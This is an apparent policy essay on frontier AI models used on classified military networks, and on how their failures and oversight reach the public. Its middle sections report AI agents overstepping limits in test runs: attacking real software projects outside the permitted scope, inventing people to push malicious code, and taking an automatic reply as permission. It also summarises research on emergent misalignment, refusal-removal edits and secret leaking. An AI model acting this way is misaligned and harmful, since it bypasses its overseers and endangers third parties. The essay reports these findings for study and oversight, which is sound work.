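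The report affected the contract, but we know of no effect on the model. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, and that the Pentagon would reevaluate the partnership. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department, or with partners outside routine technical discussions.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's order to stop using Anthropic's products. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report based on unnamed people familiar with Maven. They said that Maven, with Claude built in, was helping to find and rank targets in real time, and two of them said that most parts of the military used the combination daily. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall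 Street Journal report that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

Other accounts describe a smaller role for Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is probably an add-on and mainly helps the operator work with Maven's other parts. Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before large language models existed, and Palantir's platform offered other AI models before Claude reached classified networks.

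These descriptions may be closer than they sound. Suppose an operator asks Maven which radars near a port have moved in the past week. An older image-recognition model has found the radars, a database holds their positions, and Claude turns the question into a search and writes up the result. One reporter might call this target identification and another an interface. If the list left out a radar, the error could have come from the image model, the database or Claude. Even a well-sourced leak about an error in Maven might therefore reveal nothing about Claude.

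Officials have said more about Maven's speed than about its accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. It also notes that the government and its suppliers are sharing more about Maven than ever, and they have an obvious interest in showing it at its best. In March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described Maven's work in Iran at Palantir's own conference. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports official praise of Maven for replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems.

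The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a total of more than 13,000 targets for the first 38 days of the war. That total does not show how many targets were chosen correctly. If planners had been wrong about 1% of them, more than 130 sites would have been chosen in error.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike is the best-documented American military failure in which AI reportedly played a part, but the evidence points to old data and misplaced trust in software rather than a language model's error.

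The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* retells it in detail. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval unit. In 2019 some American analysts noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Maven used the old label and included the site among its recommended targets for the first day of strikes.

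Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts provide. Testing the software against its contract might not expose a problem like this, because the software could meet every requirement while users relied on it for something else.

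People might also have caught the error. Central Command had gone from ten specialists in preventing civilian harm to one, and no specialist reviewed the site before the strike. Such a review was not mandatory.

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame for the Minab school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed people and outdated information. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten misidentified civilians. Both happened before the military had frontier language models. Bloomberg's sources later said that Pentagon investigators had found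 over-reliance on AI to be one of several causes of the Minab strike. This is compatible with the earlier accounts, because trusting software too much is a human mistake.

The published evidence does not show that Claude contributed to the error. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether any AI model or other data-processing program was to blame. Bloomberg's account, as retold by NDTV, criticizes how staff relied on Maven but doesn't trace the error to a language model. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says that available reporting does not establish that any AI system decided to attack the school.

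Palantir later added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the feature had already found some anomalies. We don't know whether Palantir acted because of the news coverage, a request from the Pentagon or its own review.

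The Minab strike became public largely because outsiders could see that it had destroyed a school, and weapons analysts identified the missile from its fragments. If a model's wrong summary led a commander not to send out a patrol, it would leave no such evidence.

The Pentagon has not released its own findings on the Iran school strike. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played, and the department would not answer publicly while the investigation continued. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article from October, reports that officials had nearly finished the inquiry months earlier but intended to hold the report until after the elections. There has been no sign of its release since. A provision in the House defense bill would require the department to send the report to the House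 Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. In October a Pentagon official still described the investigation as "ongoing", so the 30 days would not have started.

### The Chinese ship

On September 18, CNN published accounts from four people familiar with the closest thing to a reported failure of a language model on classified material. *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in the Indian Express, summarizes the accounts. They describe a Special Operations Command analyst who, in the spring, during the war with Iran, gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information about a Chinese ship, including details from its cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program.

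The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Armed service members prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They discovered that the analyst had relied on a chatbot and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague who saw the analyst's chat might have asked how the chatbot could know what was in a container. The finished report looked like ordinary intelligence work, so its readers probably had no reason to ask.

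CNN could not determine whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or an internal government system. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it may or may not have been GenAI.mil. Neither public chatbots nor GenAI.mil are approved for the classified data involved, so if the analyst followed the rules, the chatbot was running on a classified network. But analysts under pressure to produce reports quickly may break the rules.

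Four sources make it likely that something of this kind happened, but the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a defense official who declined to comment on specific intelligence reports and said the department was committed to rigorous checks of all intelligence. In this case a check worked, but only after the operation had begun.

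It isn't known whether anyone corrected the model after the officials corrected the decision. No account names the model's developer or says that anyone told it about the error. A former senior official said that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, a public chatbot might show the same weakness when given a shipping manifest and a leading question.

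One of CNN's sources also said that AI had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence community, which suggests that the ship was not an isolated case. The statement comes from a single unnamed person and includes no number or example.

None of the cases described here is a confirmed failure of an identified frontier model on a classified network. The ship case would become one if an official confirmed it and named the tool the analyst used.

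### Complaints about the unclassified tools

Ordinary users speak more freely about GenAI.mil. Two officials with access to it talked to Vincent in September on condition of anonymity. One was so enthusiastic that the official now requires staff to run work through AI at least once before submitting it. Such orders increase the number of users whether or not the tool helps them, which is another reason not to treat user counts as a sign of quality.

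The other official pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained about being unable to build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox. (The Pentagon counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so this official may have lacked a feature that others had, or wanted something more capable.)

Both officials discussed convenience, though the first conceded that the tool is "not perfect". Users notice missing features and refusals more easily than false answers. Two officials also can't represent more than two million people, and those who agree to talk to a reporter probably have stronger opinions than their colleagues.

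Even less is known about how Grok performs for the Pentagon. Emil Michael praised it in September for its speed. Its best-known failure came in July 2025, when the version on the social network X praised Hitler. Millions of people could see the posts, and xAI apologized and changed the system within days. Far fewer people would have seen a similar fault in a version for classified networks.

### A supplier that learned from a newspaper

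A supplier can also learn things from press reports that it cannot see for itself. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two local news organizations, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and in September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The company said it had not looked at the customer's data and acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get itself.

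In this case, public feedback reached a supplier of a secretive military customer and caused a change within two months. The case is not evidence about faulty answers, because the service worked as intended and was misused. Microsoft could act because it ran the service, whereas Anthropic says it had no way to switch off Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

### Who talks to reporters

People who leak classified information risk their jobs and sometimes prison, so they are more likely to do it over children's deaths or a near-war with China than over a chatbot that invents footnotes. Reporters also favor the more serious cases, because they have limited space and need readers. The public record therefore contains far more controversial uses and dramatic errors than a random sample of cases would.

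Politics also affects which company appears in the public record. The stories about Claude's use in Venezuela and Iran came out while Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over their contract, and people on both sides had reasons to talk. Claude was also the model best established in the military's classified work at the time. Its prominence in these reports is therefore not evidence that it is less reliable than ChatGPT or Grok.

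Officials have reasons to praise AI even in private. The Pentagon's AI strategy, as Sullivan describes it, calls for reviewing the funding of exercises and experiments that fail to "meaningfully incorporate" AI. A commander who reports that a model didn't help may worry about losing funding. Parts of the strategy are in classified annexes, so outsiders can't see all the incentives officers face.

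Palantir's denial of responsibility for Minab is weak evidence because, as a vendor, it has contracts to protect. Its later change to Maven isn't an admission of fault, since a company can improve a product that met its contract.

Critics are selective too. Some of Bloomberg's sources may have opposed Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection and so had a reason to emphasize them. Former officers may prefer to blame software or old files rather than colleagues. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people about the strike and the use of AI in Iran, but all of them were anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives.

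There is also less evidence than the number of articles suggests. Dozens of outlets covered Minab and the Chinese ship, but many were retelling Bloomberg or CNN stories, which adds no evidence beyond the original sources.

### What silence is worth

Suppose that models on classified networks have had 50 serious failures, and that each independently becomes public with probability *r*. The chance that the public hears of none of them is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰. If *r* is 1%, this chance is about 60%, so we should expect silence. If *r* is 5%, it is about 8%. If *r* is 20%, it is about 1 in 70,000, and silence would be strong evidence that there had not been 50 failures.

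How much the absence of reported failures should change someone's mind depends on how often failures become public. A senator might think it equally likely that there have been five serious failures or 50, and have heard of none. If 1% of failures become public, the chance of hearing of none is 95% with five failures and 60% with 50, so she should lower her probability of 50 failures only from 50% to about 39%. If 20% become public, she should lower it to about 1 in 23,000.

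Failures probably don't become public independently of one another. In an extreme case, all 50 happen in one agency, which has a 20% chance of leaking everything and an 80% chance of leaking nothing. Each failure still has a 20% chance of becoming public, but the chance that none does is 80%, rather than the 1 in 70,000 it would be if they were independent.

Some failures are also more likely than others to become public. Suppose that two of the 50 are dramatic and each has a 50% chance of becoming public, while the other 48 are dull and each has a 0.1% chance. The public then has a 75% chance of hearing about at least one dramatic failure and a 95% chance of hearing about none of the dull ones. An outsider would see one or two alarming stories and no ordinary errors, which roughly matches the record.

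The military has withheld records of serious errors from the public before. An earlier investigation by The New York Times drew on what it called a "hidden Pentagon archive" of the air war in the Middle East. In one case from 2015, American forces in Iraq struck a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. A military review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike.

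If the chatbot in the Chinese ship episode was running on a classified network, the public record now includes one serious failure from classified use. One public case fits best with a total of about 100 serious failures if 1% become public, but with only four or five if 20% do. A failure that almost leads to war is much more likely to leak than most, so this case suggests that there were few others as dramatic and tells us almost nothing about the number of less dramatic ones.

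## Whether findings about the public model apply to the government version

Outsiders know a lot about errors in public models but very little about ordinary errors on classified networks. If a classified copy behaves like the public version, an agency can read about a fault in a research paper and warn its analysts the same day. How far the agency can rely on such findings depends on whether the supplier has changed the model's training or safeguards, and whether the agency uses the model for different work. Researchers have run experiments relevant to all three.

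### Changed training

Late in training, developers teach a model which requests to refuse, and further training can undo this. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training chatbots on a handful of harmful examples could make them comply with harmful requests in general. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened refusals, though less.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The malicious intent implied by the original examples apparently mattered more than the insecure code itself.

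More recent figures come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for the military. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) gave 31 public models and three military ones 221 questions written by US Army veterans. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of them, Claude 4.5 Opus 39.2% and GPT-5.2 4.2%. The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so the results don't measure how often these models refuse in everyday use. But they explain why a military customer would want a variant that refuses less.

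The company then edited the weights of its own EdgeRunner 20B model to suppress refusals. The share of questions the model answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. Its scores on other military tests fell by only 2% on average, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, fell by 13%. A stronger edit raised the share of questions answered to 93% but cut the military scores by 14% on average, and by 4% to 28% on individual tests.

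FitzGerald and colleagues read some of the wrong answers from heavily edited versions and found no major pattern. The reasoning was as long as before the edits but wrong more often. An analyst using such a model would see nothing unusual about the wrong answers.

Further training doesn't always weaken refusals. EdgeRunner 20B is a military version of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Before the edit, it answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the original.

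These experiments are good reasons to retest Claude Gov, which Anthropic says refuses less when it handles classified information, but they are poor evidence that it has any particular fault. EdgeRunner's edit was a crude change to a small model, while Anthropic controls the whole training process and can look for side effects and repair them. Helping an analyst with a clearance read a secret document is a legitimate task, closer to the security class example than to secretly writing bad code. FitzGerald and colleagues measured test scores, not misalignment, and their employer has an interest in the result, since they conclude that the military needs models designed for it from the ground up. No outsider has tested Claude Gov, so nobody can say publicly whether it has any of these problems.

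A retest has to be large to detect a change in how often a rare error occurs. Suppose the public model drops a condition from one in every 1,000 summaries, and the government variant does so in two. In a test of 1,000 summaries from each, the variant would have about a 14% chance of making no such error, and the public model would have about a 63% chance of making at least one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 23,500 summaries from each model.

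### Changed safeguards

A government customer may also get a model with fewer filters around it. Claude Gov's monitor, for instance, can't block anything. The best public evidence on how models behave without filters comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with the developers' filters switched off.

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI had turned off the filters against cyberattacks and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence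 of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only selected organizations can use, misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44.

These percentages are not fully reliable. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, errors in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

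In September AISI published the results of a test run entirely in simulation, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval.

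OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In Astra's system card, OpenAI calls it better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. Both results can be right, because the tasks and conditions differed. An agency that chose Astra for its good behavior on coding tasks could get the model that behaves worse in unfiltered security work.

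Public users are also unlikely to warn an agency about this sort of behavior, because the public product has filters meant to block it. AISI's rates all come from tests with the filters off, so they don't measure how much the filters would have prevented.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this by simulating the July exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model seems to suspect a test. That seems right for classified use, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones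 could make the same mistake about a real military network.

They found similar results in other companies' models, but the rates can differ a lot. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July attack from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A warning about one model is therefore a reason to test related models, but it doesn't reliably predict their rates.

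Findings about what a model can do should carry over more easily, because removing a filter doesn't remove an ability. In December AISI published results from tests on a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A government copy of either Astra model without filters would presumably have the same ability. It is less clear whether it would succeed on a real network, because a set-up error had given the models more access than AISI intended and, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack.

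### Changed tasks

Much of the research on AI and military decisions uses simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

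Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced one side's action with a more violent one, and only that side was told of the change.

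No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

Deadlines changed the results. Against the other two models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. The number of games is small, but a reversal in both models is hard to attribute to luck alone.

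Payne's games are a weak guide to how a model will do staff work, such as whether ChatGPT will leave a condition out of a summary. His models had a president's authority and had to choose an action every turn, while the models in reported military use mostly search, summarize and suggest, and a person decides what to do. No humans played, so the games don't show whether people would have been calmer under the same rules. All three models are also old by now.

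The effect of deadlines is more relevant, because staff officers work to them constantly. A model that gives balanced advice without a deadline might give different advice when the prompt requires a decision by noon. Payne has published his code and results, so an agency could run the same games on its classified model and compare the results. It could also write a test closer to its own work, such as requesting the same intelligence summary with and without a deadline.

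### From an unchanged model to an unreleased one

An agency can learn more from a fault in the public model than from a clean test result. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, write that they know of no test that can guarantee a model is reliable. Tests can only find circumstances in which it isn't. If the public ChatGPT invents footnotes, a similar government model probably does too, but a changed version may fail a test that the public one passes.

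Most findings about a public model also apply when it runs unchanged in a government cloud, as with ChatGPT Gov, if the version and settings match. Settings can greatly affect results. In the EdgeRunner tests, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the veterans' questions when it replied directly and 16.6% when it reasoned first. The agency should therefore run new tests with its own standing instructions, filters and document search, since each can cause a fault or hide one.

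The same model behaves the same way on a classified network, and it keeps any faults the developer has since corrected in the public version. Public users' complaints from a year ago may therefore be more useful to the agency than this week's. The agency also has to test the model on classified documents, because no outsider can. The network also changes the risks. An agent with no internet connection can't pressure a stranger into accepting bad code, but it might still open files it was told not to open.

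Findings about the public Claude are only a starting point for evaluating a variant such as Claude Gov. Broad abilities and common weaknesses probably survive a modest amount of further training, but refusal rates change because that was one of the aims, and accuracy may change too. The agency has to repeat on the variant any safety test it wants to rely on. If it can run both models, it can give them the same questions and study only the answers that differ, which takes less work than evaluating the variant from scratch.

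Some behavior also has different implications in government use. Pistillo and Stix warn that a model might secretly report perceived wrongdoing to the press or to company staff who lack clearances. Members of the public might disagree about whether that is a fault, but on a classified network it would be a leak of secrets.

A company might one day train a model on classified data, as the Pentagon has reportedly planned. The agency could still test it with publicly available questions, but outsiders could never check its answers. Testing the public version also wouldn't show them whether the model repeats secrets from its training, because the public version wouldn't have been trained on any.

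If a developer never releases a model, ordinary users can't produce findings about it, but outside testers can still publish some. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and it has published results on Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But testers mostly look for problems they have already thought of. AISI described finding kinds of failure that earlier models didn't have as an "urgent and open technical question". A million people using a product for unexpected purposes will find some of these failures by accident.

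### Whether faults found in secret improve the public model

Faults found in the government version can also lead to improvements in the public model. If engineers fixed the missing-bridge error in the next general model, everyone who uses the public product would benefit without knowing why. There is no publicly documented case of this happening with a fault from a classified network.

Government staff have helped fix a public product, though. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the holes were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US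 CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes "rapid feedback loops" for fixing such problems. The case shows that a company will act on a private report from a government, but the testers were working on a public product and were free to tell OpenAI what they found.

Within three months of AISI's July exercise, AISI and Anthropic had both published investigations of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and any developer can use them to check its own models. A fault on a classified network might lead to a repair, but probably not to a published investigation.

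If a fault exists only in a government variant, engineers have nothing to fix in the public model, but they might still learn something about their methods. For example, if training Claude Gov to refuse less had made it less truthful, Anthropic could avoid the same mistake when adapting Claude for hospitals or banks.

The main obstacle to applying lessons from government use to the public model is getting the information out. OpenAI has promised not to train its public models on what people type into GenAI.mil, so lessons from that platform can reach the public ChatGPT only if someone describes the problem. On a classified network, that person also needs a clearance and permission to pass the description on. Agencies, by contrast, can learn about faults in the public model from the news.

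## Government testing and secret oversight as substitutes

The person who finds a fault in a model doesn't have to be a member of the public. The CAISI testers who hijacked ChatGPT Agent told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities. A defender of closed programs could argue from this case that correction takes a competent critic, and that a tester with a clearance, real classified documents and some power over the contract may be a better critic than a million ordinary users. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* similarly argues that the military should test frontier models with the discipline it already applies to weapons.

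Government testing and secret oversight are the best reply to the worry about secrecy because they offer a replacement for outside critics. The practical difficulty is having enough official critics with the skill to examine language models, and making sure somebody acts on what they find.

### The Pentagon's testers

The Pentagon tests weapons in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers examine a system under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary users work with it under realistic conditions. For a model that summarizes intercepted messages, developmental testers might give it 3,000 messages that each contain a condition, such as "unless the bridge is still closed", and count how many of the conditions appear in the summaries. Operational testers might put it in a headquarters during an overnight exercise and see whether tired officers notice when a condition is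 missing.

In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary, and a major weapon can't normally go into full production until the director has reported on its tests.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office previously had 126 authorized civilian positions. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number has recovered only to 45.

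The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff had to follow more programs, some in fields they didn't know. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified work. Its list of programs fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO asked whether Congress needs explicit rules to ensure that the office oversees classified programs at all.

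The cuts also weakened the office's standing. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the senior civilians who lost their posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs.

GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults, but it did not find a weapon that had reached troops with one. Its audit is only indirect evidence about language models, because Congress designed the system for weapons that go into production once, while a chatbot is a rented service that changes several times a year. Programs on a faster purchasing route already get much less attention. In February 2026, the office was following only 15 of about 110 such programs.

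According to the court record on Claude Gov, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new version on prompts that resemble real tasks. But the Pentagon has not published the results, and no public report from the test director is known to measure a frontier model's accuracy on a classified network.

### Auditors and committees

Each large agency has an inspector general, who can investigate classified programs. At the Pentagon, the defense secretary may block an investigation to protect national security, but must tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Inspectors may still investigate vigorously, but they have less protection in practice than the law appears to give them.

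GAO's auditors work for Congress, so the president can't replace them in the same way. They have reviewed several aspects of the Pentagon's AI. A GAO report of October 14, 2026 found that the division responsible for "responsible AI" had filled three of its ten positions, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). A council meant to share lessons between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four of those parts said they had faced problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased. If one command had found in early 2025 that its model dropped conditions from summaries, it would have had no council meeting at which to warn the others.

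GAO has also reviewed 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon. That review covered how agencies buy AI and share what they learn about buying it, not how often a model is wrong.

*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. The finding shows that an official auditor can test a model directly and embarrass its maker. But it concerns deliberate misuse, so it provides little evidence about the summaries an honest analyst receives.

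Auditors need to know where AI is used on classified networks before they can audit it. The Pentagon's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones when GAO examined it in 2022. The Pentagon may have a fuller list by now, but no public audit up to December 2026 is known to have tested a frontier model on classified work.

Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, read secret reports and withhold funding. A senator who suspects a problem can therefore do more about it than a newspaper can. But the armed services and intelligence committees have small staffs and many programs to watch, and depend heavily on what agencies tell them.

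Outsiders also now find it harder to tell who is in charge. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in the fall of 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence." Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's website now lists only two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. Congress can presumably find out by asking, but a contractor or soldier with a complaint may not know whom to ask.

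### The civilian testing center

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal body that tests AI models before their release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its older relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies take part in the evaluations and give feedback.

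The agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) took this to mean that such tests would happen, but NIST did not say that any had taken place. The main purpose is to measure dangerous abilities before release, so a classified test might check whether a model can help build a weapon. That test wouldn't show whether a copy used at a headquarters misreads intercepted communications.

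CAISI has shown that it can do careful work. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. The warning was specific and useful, but an American agency had little political reason to suppress it.

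In June 2026 White House officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments and to remove its May announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center continued testing. By November it had a new name, CAISSI, which included "Super Intelligence", but no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hoped this would bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared that politics would shape its findings.

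Security agencies are meanwhile taking a larger role. A June 2 executive order asks companies to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Models are selected using a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision. The benchmark covers cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that dropped the condition from every summary.

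The program is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing. The government finalized the details in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

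The benchmark is secret because a hacker who knew it could work out which attacks the government can't detect. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary even for Congress and gives GAO no role. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), worries that the same agencies both write the standard and judge models against it, with nobody qualified to catch their errors. It proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, whose experts often already hold clearances, as independent assessors who could check the agencies' work without making the secrets public.

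### Apollo Research's testing plan

In October 2025, Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI for hidden misalignment, proposed a way to adapt the Pentagon's two stages to frontier models. They argued that models built for classified networks will probably never reach the public, so independent researchers will never examine them. Official testers would have to find the problems that those researchers might have caught.

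Their plan starts with developmental testing. Testers would check whether a model conceals what it is doing or works against the people in charge of it, and whether the controls around it would contain the damage if it did. A model that did well enough would then undergo the same kinds of tests in realistic conditions, starting with low-stakes, unclassified work such as routine document processing. If it behaved suspiciously, the testers would send it back to the first stage, where they could replay the situation thousands of times to learn what it might have done next.

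Starting with unclassified work protects secrets from a model that nobody has reason to trust yet. It would also let testers discuss early failures with the developer's ordinary engineers. But testers would be late to find any fault that appears only with classified material.

Before testing begins, the agency would set acceptable failure rates, the number of tests and the access testers need. Officials who set the standard after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever they get, especially if commanders are already asking for the product. Pistillo and Stix would also write the acceptable failure rates into prototype contracts as measures of success. A company whose model failed more often than allowed would not get the larger contract that normally follows.

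They admit that nobody can yet name a precise safe threshold for this kind of misbehavior, so they use the limits to exclude clearly bad results. They also suggest that the acceptable rate could be zero for some uses, such as combat, but no test can establish a rate of zero. To be 95% sure of catching a model that fails once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000.

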